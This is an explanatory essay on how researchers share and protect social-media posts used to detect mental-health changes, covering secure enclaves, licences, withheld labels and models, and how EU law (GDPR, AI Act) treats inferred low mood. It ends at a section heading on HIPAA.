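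Researchers can check whether synthetic text exposes the real data used to train the model by looking for copied passages or by running a membership inference test, which measures whether an attacker could tell that a particular person's data was in the training set. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) describes a set of artificial case notes that relies on such checks instead of formal differential privacy. Passing them shows that the attacks the researchers tried did not work, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

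### Sharing measurements instead of text

A team can also withhold the posts and share only measurements of them. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* (Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea, 2022) studied 5,854 Reddit users who had written that they were diagnosed with depression. Words linked to anxiety and sadness became more common in their posts before that statement and less common afterwards. The team withheld the text, but for each post it released the time between the post and the statement, and scores for how often the post uses words from categories such as sadness or health. Other researchers can use this data to repeat the main analysis without reading anyone's posts.

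Releasing scores instead of the posts themselves protects people well against a curious reader. It protects them less well against someone who has the original posts, which Biester and colleagues note were readily available in a public archive. The same post always gets the same scores, so in principle someone could score the public posts and look for matching rows in the released data. Averaging the scores over a week would make this much harder, but it would also hide a change that happened overnight.

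The bigger drawback is that the team has to decide in advance what other people can study. The organisers of the 2025 shared task could not have added well-being scores and summaries to a table of word counts, and researchers can't use a language model to look for the reason behind a change if they have only numbers. One compromise is to publish the measurements and give the text only to researchers who sign a contract that forbids re-identification.

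## What do licences and secure data enclaves prevent?

A contract that forbids re-identification limits who may read the posts and what those readers may do, but it works only if they follow it, and the posts remain as revealing as before. A data enclave depends less on trust because users can't take a copy of the data away. CLPsych organisers have relied on both, and in 2022 they had to fall back on the contract alone a few days before a deadline.

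### Four ways to get the data

TalkLife decides which researchers may use its posts. Tsakalidis and colleagues signed the licence and submitted their proposal, then received the whole collection in a secure environment and picked out the 500 timelines there.

The University of Maryland involves more people in deciding who can use its Reddit dataset. The university says applicants must show that an ethics board or equivalent panel at their own institution has approved the project. A supervisor's approval isn't enough for a graduate student. The request then goes to a committee of five volunteers set up by the American Association of Suicidology. One is Philip Resnik, the project's lead investigator, and the association chose the other four or has ties to them. Three of the five review each request, depending on who is available. The committee brings in people who know about suicide and have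 no stake in the applicant's paper. The approval requirement also sends some American teams to an ethics board they might otherwise never have approached.

The eRisk competitions require much less. To get access to the 2020 collection, researchers fill in a user agreement and send it to the organisers, and they may use the data only for research. eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026 still required such a form. The 2020 collection contains long posting histories from people who had self-harmed and people who had not, and some users' answers to a depression questionnaire. This openness attracts many researchers, and 128 teams registered for the 2025 competition.

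NORC, a non-profit research institution at the University of Chicago, has run a data enclave since 2006 for clients such as government agencies. NORC and the University of Maryland built a separate part of it for mental-health data. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes its first use in a CLPsych shared task, with tweets that people had donated. The company that held the tweets signed one agreement with NORC, and NORC signed agreements with the teams. Without this arrangement, the company would have had to deal with 21 teams and trust the security of all their computers.

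The enclave also allowed the organisers to relax the requirement for ethics approval. Teams could use a copy of the Maryland dataset inside the enclave without getting their own approval, according to CLPsych's page for the 2021 task. A team that wanted a copy for its own computers still had to apply in the normal way.

| | Who decides | What they check | Where the posts are | Likely response to a breach |
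|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkLife | The company | Proposal, ethics approval, type of institution | A secure environment | End the licence |
| Maryland dataset | Three members of a five-person committee | Application with proof of ethics approval | The applicant's computers | Demand deletion, refuse later requests |
| eRisk | The organisers | A completed user agreement | The researcher's computers | Demand deletion, exclude the team |
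| NORC enclave | The organisers and NORC | A signed agreement, then all files going in or out | Servers that NORC controls | Close the account |

The last column is an inference, because the public descriptions of these arrangements don't mention penalties, though the agreements themselves may. An enclave can close a researcher's account without their cooperation, but if a researcher has a copy on their own computer and promises to delete it, nobody else can be sure that they have.

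### A working day in the enclave

Suppose a student on one of the 2022 teams wants to test an idea on a timeline like Maya's. She logs in through a browser with her password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. This opens a Windows desktop that runs on NORC's servers. From there she connects to a group of more powerful machines hosted by Amazon, where she runs her code and keeps track of the remaining computing budget.

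She can read post 7, but she can't download it, print it or paste it into a search engine. As Tsakalidis and colleagues explain, the enclave has no internet access and its clipboard doesn't connect to the user's own computer. If she needs a program that isn't there, she has to ask NORC to bring it in. NORC scans the files and a person reviews them, since they might contain a virus or code that opens a way out of the enclave. In 2022, one popular program for splitting up text didn't work there because it needed a further 13 megabytes of files from the internet. When the team has finished, it asks NORC to export its predictions.

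MacAvaney and colleagues report that a reviewer checks every export for information that shouldn't leave the enclave. NORC partly bases its security on the Five Safes, a framework for considering the project, people, setting, data and outputs separately.

These controls are good at preventing bulk copying. Someone who steals the student's laptop or breaks into her university's servers won't find the posts there. But the student could still photograph her screen or type a sentence from post 7 into her phone. MacAvaney and colleagues acknowledge that users can see private data, so the records in the enclave still need to be de-identified, and users still need to promise not to identify anyone.

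The same controls slowed the work. In 2021, teams waited longer than expected for their accounts and then for their software, although NORC had installed more than 4,000 packages in advance. NORC's support staff worked in a single US time zone, which was hard on teams in other time zones. Of the 21 teams that joined, only five submitted results by the deadline. Some teams also dropped out in 2025, when they used their own machines, but 14 of the 26 registered teams submitted something.

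### The week before the deadline in 2022

About a week before the 2022 deadline, a technical problem stopped several teams from running their code in the enclave. Tsakalidis and colleagues call the problem unprecedented and say it was outside NORC's control. For the last few days of the competition, they distributed the data outside the enclave, relying on the agreements the teams had already signed.

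The organisers did this to avoid eliminating teams that had worked hard throughout the competition. To treat all teams equally, they also offered the data to those that hadn't had the problem. They marked the results produced inside the enclave because those teams had fewer computing resources.

Treating the teams fairly meant making more copies of the posts. Nine teams submitted predictions for moments of change. Six of them made their best entry outside the enclave, and a seventh made one of its five entries outside it. The posts had therefore probably reached the computers of at least seven teams, where they were protected mainly by a promise.

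About 100 of the timelines came from the Maryland collection and 15 from eRisk, both of which had their own access rules. In 2021 the organisers waived the separate ethics approval for the Maryland data because teams could see it only inside the enclave. If the 2022 teams had the same waiver, that reason no longer applied once the posts left the enclave.

Nobody has reported a leak from these copies. But the organisers' account doesn't mention whether an ethics board approved the change, or whether anyone confirmed that the teams later deleted the data. The paper discloses the release in its section on the enclave, but its ethical statement mentions only the agreements and the enclave, so someone who read just that statement would think the posts had stayed inside.

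The deadline was hard to move because workshops like this one are part of a larger conference, and CLPsych's 2021 page describes the conference's deadline for papers as strict and unmovable. But the organisers could have let the affected teams finish in the enclave after the workshop and publish later. The 2021 teams had kept their access for several months after the competition. Of the 18 participants from 2022 who answered a survey, half said they had faced many difficulties in the enclave but would have produced results there if it hadn't failed.

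Waiting would have been better, because a team can publish its results the following year, but nobody can reliably recall a copied post. Still, waiting is hard to choose when fifty people have spent weeks on their entries and are asking for help. Future organisers could decide before the competition starts, when no team has anything to lose yet, what will happen if the enclave fails. Tsakalidis and colleagues recommend a longer period for final testing, a two-week trial with part of the data, and long-term funding for partnerships with enclaves.

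### The cost of control

Running the enclave was expensive, so the 2022 organisers could accept only 15 teams, or about 50 people. They received 37 requests. Two reviewers read the applications with names removed and judged how relevant each team's background was, how likely the team was to finish the task and what software it needed. The organisers accepted 13 teams and merged five other applicants into two more, so 18 of the 37 requests succeeded.

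Having fewer readers is better for Maya, but the limit came from the budget, and the paper's listed criteria don't include how well a team would protect the posts. The criteria also tend to favour groups already working in the field. A student with an unusual idea and no track record would probably have scored badly, though they may be no more likely to misuse the data than an established professor.

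MacAvaney and colleagues suggest admitting researchers gradually, without a shared deadline, as happens with MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records. NORC could then handle requests at a steady pace, and a day's delay would matter less to researchers in other time zones. Without a deadline, the 2022 organisers would also have had much less reason to send the data out.

### Keeping the posts off other companies' servers

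Tseriotou and colleagues prohibited teams in the 2025 shared task from redistributing the Reddit posts. They also banned third-party language models that would require sending any of the data to the provider's servers.

The second ban rules out most commercial chatbots. When someone pastes a timeline into one, the text goes to the company's computers. The company hasn't signed the agreement that binds the team. It may keep a copy for a while, and its staff may be able to read the text. Using an outside company's hardware isn't necessarily a problem, since NORC's enclave ran partly on Amazon's servers. A company that rents out computers doesn't need to read what its customers store on them, whereas a chatbot has to process the text to answer.

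Teams complied by running models that anyone can download. Tseriotou and colleagues report that all the 2025 participants used private or self-hosted systems. In 2026, Ziaei Bideh and colleagues kept the data on servers behind a firewall and ran three downloadable models there, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* describes a much smaller set-up, with one graphics card and models of a few billion parameters.

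Buyanov and colleagues also used only local models, which they say reduced the exposure of the data but constrained their experiments. The rule favours teams with good hardware, and Ziaei Bideh and colleagues note that not everyone can run models as large as theirs. But a bigger model isn't always better when there are so few examples to learn from. When the MKC team trained two versions of the same model to detect moments of change, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 0.53 and the version with 8 billion scored 0.49.

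The evidence that teams followed the rule comes from the teams themselves, and an organiser can't tell from a file of predictions which computer produced it. NORC's enclave, by contrast, had no internet connection, so a team working inside it couldn't have sent a post to a chatbot company.

It can also be unclear what counts as redistribution. Buyanov and colleagues had too few training examples, so they gave a local model passages from the dataset and had it write 500 new texts for each category. Sharing these texts wouldn't mean sharing the posts, but some might closely resemble the passages they were based on. An agreement could settle this by listing the derived materials it covers.

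### The myPersonality password

The well-known myPersonality dataset shows how this kind of agreement can fail. It came from an app that gave personality tests to about six million Facebook users, many of whom also agreed to share profile information for research. The academics who ran the project removed the names and let other researchers register as collaborators under its terms. New Scientist reported in May 2018 that more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions had done so.

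A lecturer gave a username and password to students for a course project, and the students included them in code they posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The login worked for about four years, and anyone could have found it with a quick web search. It gave access to the personality scores of 3.1 million people and 22 million status updates from more than 150,000 people. The data listed each person by an ID code instead of a name.

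The lecturer and the students seem to have been careless rather than malicious. A contract does little to prevent carelessness, because it takes effect mainly when someone notices a breach, which in this case took years. The students may not have known the terms, and a stranger who found the password would not have agreed to them. The leak doesn't prove that anyone misused the data, but when several people share a login, it is hard to tell a stranger's download from a legitimate one.

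The number of people with access matters a great deal. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.5%, a figure invented for this example. With the 53 people who took part in the 2022 shared task, the chance of a leak is about 23%. With 280 people, it is about 75%, even if each person is just as careful.

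NORC's enclave would have stopped this leak at two points. The password alone wouldn't have been enough to log in, and someone who got in couldn't have downloaded the data. Where researchers do receive copies, the provider could add a different invented timeline to each one. If that timeline later appeared online, the provider would know whose copy had leaked. The provider still wouldn't catch someone who kept a copy and used it in private.

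### Platforms have their own interests

TalkLife has reason to choose researchers carefully, since a leak could drive its users away. It also has a commercial interest in their findings, because better detection of moments of change could improve TalkCampus, a service for universities that runs on TalkLife's platform. TalkCampus gives each university a monthly report on usage and trends, without identifying students. If it detects that a student is in crisis, it alerts the university's support services and, where necessary, the emergency services.

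That isn't a reason to distrust the research, and students may benefit from a better product. But a company in this position might be keener to license a study that improves its alerts than one that examines whether they do harm. An independent committee like Maryland's has less reason to favour either. According to TalkLife's research page, the organisations in one project, with Harvard, MIT and Microsoft Research, had no commercial or funding arrangements with each other. A similar statement for every project would help users judge who benefits from their posts.

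Reddit's commercial interest is more direct, because it sells access to posts. Meltwater, which monitors media for businesses, announced in February 2026 that it had become an official Reddit data partner (Meltwater, 2026). According to Business2Community, Meltwater processes public posts and comments from more than 100,000 Reddit communities. Its customers mostly want to know what consumers think of products. ZDNET reports that Reddit bars its partners from using the content for background checks, facial recognition or government surveillance.

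These bans cover some of the worst uses of a detected moment of change, such as an employer screening job applicants. But Reddit can act only after it learns of a breach, and a partner's customer could look up one person's posts without disclosing why. Marketing companies may therefore have easier access to public posts than a student who needs approval from an ethics board and a committee to see the Maryland dataset.

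### Reddit's rules for researchers, and the copies outside them

A team that wanted to gather posts as the 2022 organisers did would now need Reddit's permission. According to Business2Community, the terms of Reddit's programming interface would let the team use the data only for purposes that Reddit had expressly allowed.

Reddit is building a separate route for academics, Reddit for Researchers, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing private data. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* says the programme is for non-commercial research. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports that dozens of researchers had joined the test version, some to study how people share health information or to recruit for clinical trials. OpenMined and Reddit planned an external board to approve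 requests and were still asking how open its reviews should be.

The plan describes the board's members as people from the research community. They would know how to judge a study's methods but might not know what members of a suicide-support forum would object to. The board could include some forum members, much as the Maryland committee includes people connected with a suicide-prevention association.

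Reddit's newer rules can't do much about copies that already exist. The Maryland dataset came from a large collection of Reddit posts that was already circulating in 2015, and public archives hold many later posts too. Someone the Maryland committee turned down could therefore gather many of the same posts elsewhere without signing anything.

For Reddit data, controlling access mainly protects the labels that researchers added, because the posts themselves are publicly archived. In the Maryland dataset, experts rated the suicide risk of 245 people who had posted in the suicide-support forum, and crowdsourced annotators rated 621. A malicious user could use those ratings to find the most vulnerable people without reading thousands of posts. For TalkLife data, controlling access also protects the posts, because there is no known public archive of them.

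## Does withholding code and labels still protect anyone?

A licence or an enclave protects the people whose posts are in a dataset, but not other people, because anyone with a finished detector can run it on a stranger's posts. Restricted release is meant to keep the detector, and the means of building one, away from people who would misuse it.

Tsakalidis and colleagues mentioned the idea in one sentence in 2022 without arguing for it, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Anyone can download a general-purpose language model. Timelines in which careful readers have marked every change are much scarcer, because making them takes money and people willing to read many distressing posts. Without labels, a data broker can't train a detector or test how well one works. If researchers withhold the labels and the trained model, a determined company could still repeat the work, but a less patient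 person would probably give up. The public seems to lose little, since few other people have a use for the labels or the model.

However, the labels cost less than this suggests. At about five minutes per timeline, the three TalkLife annotators needed:

3 × 500 × 5 minutes = 7,500 minutes = 125 hours

That figure leaves out the training sessions, the spot checks and the work on the guidelines, and clinicians would have charged more than humanities graduates. Even so, an insurer could easily afford the total, though a jealous ex-partner probably wouldn't go to the trouble.

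### What researchers keep back and what they publish

A project of this kind produces several things that a team could withhold.

| Item | What a misuser would gain | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Private details about the people in the dataset, and text to train on | Licence or enclave |
| Labels | The dates of those people's worst days, and the answers a model learns from | Shared under agreement |
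| Annotation guidelines | A description of what to look for in anyone's posts | Public since 2022 |
| Code | Weeks of saved programming, but no working detector | Often public |
| Trained model | A detector that is ready to use | Withheld in the one case below |
| Prompts | Instructions that turn a general model into a rough detector | Sometimes public |

The 2022 paper that suggested restricting code and labels also linked to its annotation guidelines on GitHub. The guidelines contain specific examples and were written for people with no clinical training, so someone could misuse them to label new posts or write a prompt.

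In *Sig-Networks Toolkit*, Tseriotou, Chan and colleagues (2023) released open-source software for modelling text over time, including mood changes in social media threads. The team included Adam Tsakalidis and Maria Liakata, who had both put their names to the 2022 suggestion. At least three teams from the 2026 shared task have also posted their code: Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, Buyanov and colleagues, and Zhyrko and colleagues. The last two also published their prompts.

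*LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026), which Liakata also co-authored, promises to release its code once the paper is accepted. But it says that its labelled TalkLife data and trained models are "not intended for public release", because the data are sensitive and someone might misuse them. Researchers in this field now seem comfortable publishing code but still hold back labels and, in this case, models.

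This is a sensible place to draw the line, because code alone is of little use. Buyanov and colleagues tried to train TempoFormer, a specialist model for detecting change, on the 2026 data, but couldn't get it to train properly before the deadline. Their best later attempt scored 0.429, compared with 0.572 for the organisers' version of the same model. They had the labels and knew the field, so someone trying to misuse the model with only the code would probably do worse.

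### What a general model can do without the labels

Someone intent on misuse could skip training a model and ask a general language model to find mental-health changes in a person's posts. The 2026 shared task, which scored prompted and trained systems on the same posts, gives some idea of how well this works.

| System | Labels it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), zero-shot | None | 0.272 |
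| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), prompted by Zhyrko and colleagues | Five worked examples | 0.442 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, trained by the MKC team | About 500 samples | 0.55 |
| Small classifiers by Ziaei Bideh and colleagues | Timelines of 30 people | 0.572 |
| TempoFormer, trained by the organisers | Labelled timelines | 0.572 |

The first and last rows support restricted release, because training on labels doubled the score. The rows between them weaken the case, because Zhyrko and colleagues closed more than half of that gap with five examples: a switch, an escalation, both at once, neither, and a first post with no earlier post to compare it to. Someone intent on misuse could make up five similar examples in an afternoon. The examples may not account for all of the improvement, though, since the two prompts probably differed in other ways.

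Thirty people is also a small number, and the design of Ziaei Bideh and colleagues' system helps explain why it was enough. The general language models, which can already recognize despair in writing, rate how strongly each post expresses healthy and unhealthy states of mind. The small classifiers therefore only need the labels to learn which patterns in those ratings go with a switch or an escalation.

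The LiFT study gives more reason to think that labels still matter. Ali and colleagues tested five downloadable models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the 2022 TalkLife and Reddit data. Their scores are averaged over all three labels, including "no change", so they aren't comparable with those in the table. With a prompt and up to three examples, the largest model scored between 0.29 and 0.30 on TalkLife. In 2022, a program that labelled every post "no change" scored 0.305 on the same measure, and the best trained model scored 0.580. The test posts weren't identical, but the prompted model clearly did far worse than the trained one.

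*TempoFormer* (2024), which introduced the specialist model, had already reported a similar result. Mistral, another downloadable model, did barely better than random guessing when it judged single posts, even with ten examples. Withholding labels therefore probably gave strangers some real protection in 2022, when the available general models were even weaker.

LiFT trains general models to follow changes over time. It trains them first on counselling conversations, then on Twitter threads about rumours, and finally on labelled TalkLife timelines. The researchers then tested the models on Reddit timelines, which had not been used in training.

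| Reddit timelines, three examples in the prompt | Prompt only | After LiFT training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The smaller model improved a great deal, so what it had learned elsewhere, including from TalkLife users, carried over to people on another platform. That is a good reason to withhold the trained model, since someone could misuse it on Reddit without labelling anything. But the larger model did almost as well from the prompt alone. If this holds for still larger models, withholding the labels will protect people less each year.

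These studies did not test the strongest commercial models, because researchers were restricted from sending posts to outside companies. Someone who copies public posts to misuse them hasn't agreed to those restrictions. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model, so the published scores probably understate what a misuser could do with a prompt. I don't know by how much. To find out, the researchers best placed to test this would have to break their agreements or use posts whose writers had consented to such testing.

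### How good does a misuser's detector have to be?

An F1 score measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which may not matter to someone misusing a model. Sam wants to know when Maya was at her lowest. He could find that out by reading eight posts himself, without knowing whether her third post meets the 2026 definition of a switch.

Labels matter more to someone who wants to sort thousands of people, especially if mistakes are expensive, as they might be for a data broker with paying customers. But the broker could label some timelines itself. At the TalkLife pace, one reader could label 30 timelines in two and a half hours, and three readers who each read all 30 would need seven and a half hours in total. The 2026 labels were much more detailed and would have taken longer, but a broker could do without most of the detail.

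Withholding labels now mainly delays people who want accuracy on a large scale, perhaps by days. I think that delay is too short to count as a safeguard for the public. The better reason to withhold labels is that they mark the worst days of the real people in the dataset, which will remain sensitive however much general models improve.

### The autism models that researchers deleted

Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe a more drastic course in *Addendum*. They had collected 6.5 million tweets from people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic and from a comparison group, and trained models to tell the two groups apart. The model for single tweets was right 73% of the time, and the model for whole profiles reached an F1 of 0.805. They wanted to make screening affordable for people with little access to a diagnosis.

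The researchers had no explicit consent from the people who wrote the tweets. They never shared the data or the models, and they deleted both after the analysis. In the addendum, they list those they feared would misuse the work, including employers, governments, medical insurers and universities choosing between applicants. They recommend pausing research on predicting autism from social media, and suggest asking autistic people whether such tools would be useful at all. They kept the paper in print as a "case study" of what is possible.

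Deletion protects the people in the dataset well from then on, because a deleted file can't be stolen. It protects other autistic people less. The paper still gives the search terms, the dates and the kinds of model, and the labels came from a hashtag, so a misuser with access to old tweets could rebuild the dataset without paying annotators. Deleting a moment-of-change model would set a misuser back further, because people don't use a hashtag to mark when their mood drops sharply.

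It also means that nobody can now examine what the models learned. Jaiswal and colleagues call the hashtag an imperfect proxy for self-reported autism, so the models may partly have learned to recognise people who talk about autism rather than autistic people. An outsider could have checked this by running the models on posts by autistic people who never use the hashtag. If the models had failed to identify them, a university would have had one less reason to want such a model.

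### What secrecy costs

Published work in this field contains mistakes. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues report that one of their own 2026 submissions used only part of its training data and scored 0.279, barely above the zero-shot model. They noticed the error themselves, but other teams might miss theirs, and public code gives outsiders a chance to find them. Zhyrko and colleagues note that low reproducibility was already a complaint in earlier reviews of research on language and mental health.

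Public code isn't enough to check every result. Ali and colleagues trained each of their LiFT models only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance in the training. They acknowledge this and recommend repeating the training, but an outsider would need the labelled TalkLife posts as well as the code to do that.

Withholding code and labels also affects outside critics more than large platforms. A large platform can label its own users' posts, so it loses nothing if academics keep their labelled posts private. A charity that suspects the platform's alerts miss Black users has no posts, labels or model of its own, so it may have only published research to work with. The earlier argument that the public loses little from restricted release doesn't account for groups like this, which would use a detector to show where it fails.

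### Release on application, and test servers

Instead of publishing everything or deleting it, researchers could release labels and trained models on application, much as the University of Maryland does with its Reddit data. A committee would ask what the applicant wants to test, and could turn down a marketing company while accepting a team that wants to repeat the LiFT experiments. But an approved applicant can pass on a model file, just as they can pass on posts. The committee would also have to be willing to approve critics of the research.

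Another option is a test server, which holds the correct labels and scores the flags that people submit. The 2026 shared task used one on Codabench, a website that hosts such competitions, and some teams kept testing new versions after the competition ended. A server like this can't help anyone target a stranger, because it scores flags only for a fixed set of posts.

The server can still leak labels if it scores too many uploads. Suppose someone changes the flag on one post from "no change" to "switch" and uploads the file again. The F1 score for switches goes up if the post is a switch and down if it isn't. Repeating this for every post would reveal every switch label, so the organisers need to limit the number of uploads or round the scores.

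A score also doesn't show what went wrong. Tsakalidis and colleagues looked at the posts their 2022 model had flagged and found that it had misclassified cheerfulness as a change, which a score alone would not have revealed. A team could instead host its trained model and let people submit their own text, so that a critic could test it on invented timelines. But a stalker could also submit a real person's posts, so the team would still need an application process to check who was using the model and what for.

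A test server could reveal more than it does now on some questions without showing anyone a post. If the people who wrote the test posts agreed to give their age, sex and ethnicity, the server could return a separate score for each group. The charity could then ask the platform to run its detector on those posts and publish the results. This would require recruiting far more people than the ten in the 2026 test set.

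## Which laws apply when nobody is doing research?

Ethics boards, data use agreements and enclaves bind researchers, but not a firm that copies public posts and runs its own detector. Suppose such a firm follows Maya's public account, works out who she is, infers that her mood collapsed last week and sells that inference under her name. A gambling site or her employer might buy it. Whether this is legal depends largely on where Maya lives.

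Research papers on these tools offer little legal guidance. Gooding and Kariotis (2021), in *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology*, reviewed 132 studies of algorithms in mental health care, 53 of them about social media. None discussed legal issues in any depth, and only seven mentioned them in passing.

### Is a collapsed mood health data in the European Union?

If Maya lives in Dublin, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even if the firm is in Texas, because the law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. To use any personal data, the firm needs one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6. Article 9 also prohibits the use of certain kinds of sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Health data includes any personal data that reveals information about a person's physical or mental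 health.

Maya never wrote that she was ill, but EU law can treat information as sensitive if readers can deduce a sensitive fact from it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published declarations online. If a declaration named the person's partner, readers could infer the person's probable sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

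The Court decided that a difference in wording within Article 9 doesn't justify weaker protection for some kinds of sensitive data. The firm might otherwise argue that health is covered more narrowly, because the article refers to data "concerning" health but data "revealing" someone's politics or religion.

Two later rulings make it harder for the firm to use its own inaccuracy as a defence, because they mean that a flag that is probably wrong can still be health data. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. In 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists (C-21/23), it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

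It remains unclear whether a bad week is a matter of health. Maya is unhappy because her partner left her, and unhappiness isn't an illness. A firm could more easily argue that the flag isn't health data if it sold it as "recently single" rather than "declining mental health". Heike Felzmann and Rónán Kennedy argued in SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* (2016), before the GDPR applied, that personal data become sensitive once someone processes them in a way that allows even preliminary conclusions about a person's mental health. A court would probably agree in Maya's case, since the firm is selling a sign of distress. But the rulings above concern partners' names, browsing and medicine orders, so the legal status of an inferred mood is unsettled.

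### What did Maya make public?

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", and the firm would certainly rely on it. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court accepted that social media users can make data public in this sense if they knowingly choose settings that let anyone see the data. If Maya had written "my depression is back" on an open account, the exception would probably cover that statement.

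Maya didn't publish the date of her collapse, though. Felzmann and Kennedy thought that someone who regularly complains online about going to work would struggle to deny having revealed their state of mind. They found it much harder to argue that people reveal it through the timing and number of their posts, or through phrases that seem innocuous on their own. The firm's model might use both kinds of evidence. If Maya posted under a pseudonym, she also never made public that the posts were hers.

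In 2024, the Court limited the exception in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems against Meta (C-446/21). Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this didn't allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, from outside its platform, to personalise adverts. By analogy, one sad public post by Maya wouldn't allow the firm to gather more evidence about her mental health. The analogy is imperfect because all of the firm's evidence comes from posts she made public herself, so this point is unsettled too.

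Even if the firm won that argument, it would still need a lawful basis under Article 6. Without Maya's consent, it would probably have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh hers, which is difficult when its business is selling gambling sites information about people at their lowest. It would also have to tell her that it has her data. Under Article 14, a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally inform them within a month, or when it first passes the data on if that is sooner. People seldom discover that someone has exploited their low mood, but they would if firms obeyed this rule.

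Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Maya could also sue for compensation. Collecting the money from a foreign firm can be hard, as European regulators found after fining Clearview AI, a US company that built a face-recognition database from online photos.

### Could the firm call its work research?

The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research on sensitive data if the research has a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. A university studying moments of change might qualify, but a firm selling a fact about a named woman would not.

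A company that trains a detector as "research" and later sells access to it is harder to classify. The GDPR accepts privately funded research but has no precise test for what counts as scientific. EU governments discussed a test in a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under that draft, scientific research should be independent and verifiable and add to general knowledge, although the results may serve commercial interests. Calling the work research wouldn't be enough. Developing and testing the detector might meet this standard, but running it on Maya's posts for a paying customer wouldn't.

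### What has the Digital Omnibus changed?

The May draft is part of the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. By early December 2026, it had not changed the GDPR.

A leaked early draft of the Digital Omnibus would have helped the firm a great deal by limiting sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" something sensitive. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have remained protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. Maya's detected collapse would also have lost its protection. The campaign network EDRi objected in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that modern discrimination works through inference. The Commission left the limit out of its final proposal,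 as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

Some think that regulators and courts read Article 9 too broadly. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from the privacy think tank CIPL, argues that this diverts companies' limited resources from the risks that matter most to people. That worry has little bearing on a product designed to find people in distress, though it is reasonable for a shop that happens to sell cold remedies.

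EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

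The governments' position would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, though people could object. The Council of the EU's May draft also contained an exception for sensitive data that get into training sets by accident, but not for projects that need such data for their purpose. A company that trains a mood detector on people's distress does need such data, so it could not use the exception if that limit survives.

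### Why the AI Act's emotion ban leaves out text

The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban may not stop Maya's employer from tracking her mood through her written posts, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data, which include facial images, result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

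The Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the ban, so it doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of an employer using webcams to track whether call-centre staff are angry, which is banned. The employer could analyse the staff's chat messages for anger without breaching this ban, but the GDPR would still apply. A detector that also measured how someone types might fall under the ban, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic.

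The reasons for the ban apply to text as well. *Recital 44* of the Act justifies it on the grounds that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that the systems are unreliable and generalise poorly. The TalkLife-trained model also generalised poorly, finding almost no switches on Reddit. One argument for treating text differently is that people have more control over their words than over their faces. Another is that a ban on analysing text could catch harmless software that sorts angry customer emails. Lawmakers could exempt such software and still ban employers from identifying when their staff were at a low point.

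The AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, posting a picture of your face on social media doesn't mean you consent to its inclusion in such a database. The Act has no equivalent ban on collecting people's posts to build a database of their moods.

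Other parts of the Act do cover text. An employer that used the flag to decide on promotions, or an insurer that used it to price life insurance, would probably be using a "high-risk" system, whatever kind of data it analysed. Such systems must meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and risk management, but the EU has delayed these rules for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*. The delay is part of a separate AI package that received final approval in mid-2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports.

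A gambling site that targeted Maya might breach a different ban, on AI that causes significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, though its use of AI isn't clearly high-risk. It isn't settled whether a temporary low mood could count as a disability under that ban.

### HIPAA and Washington's health data law

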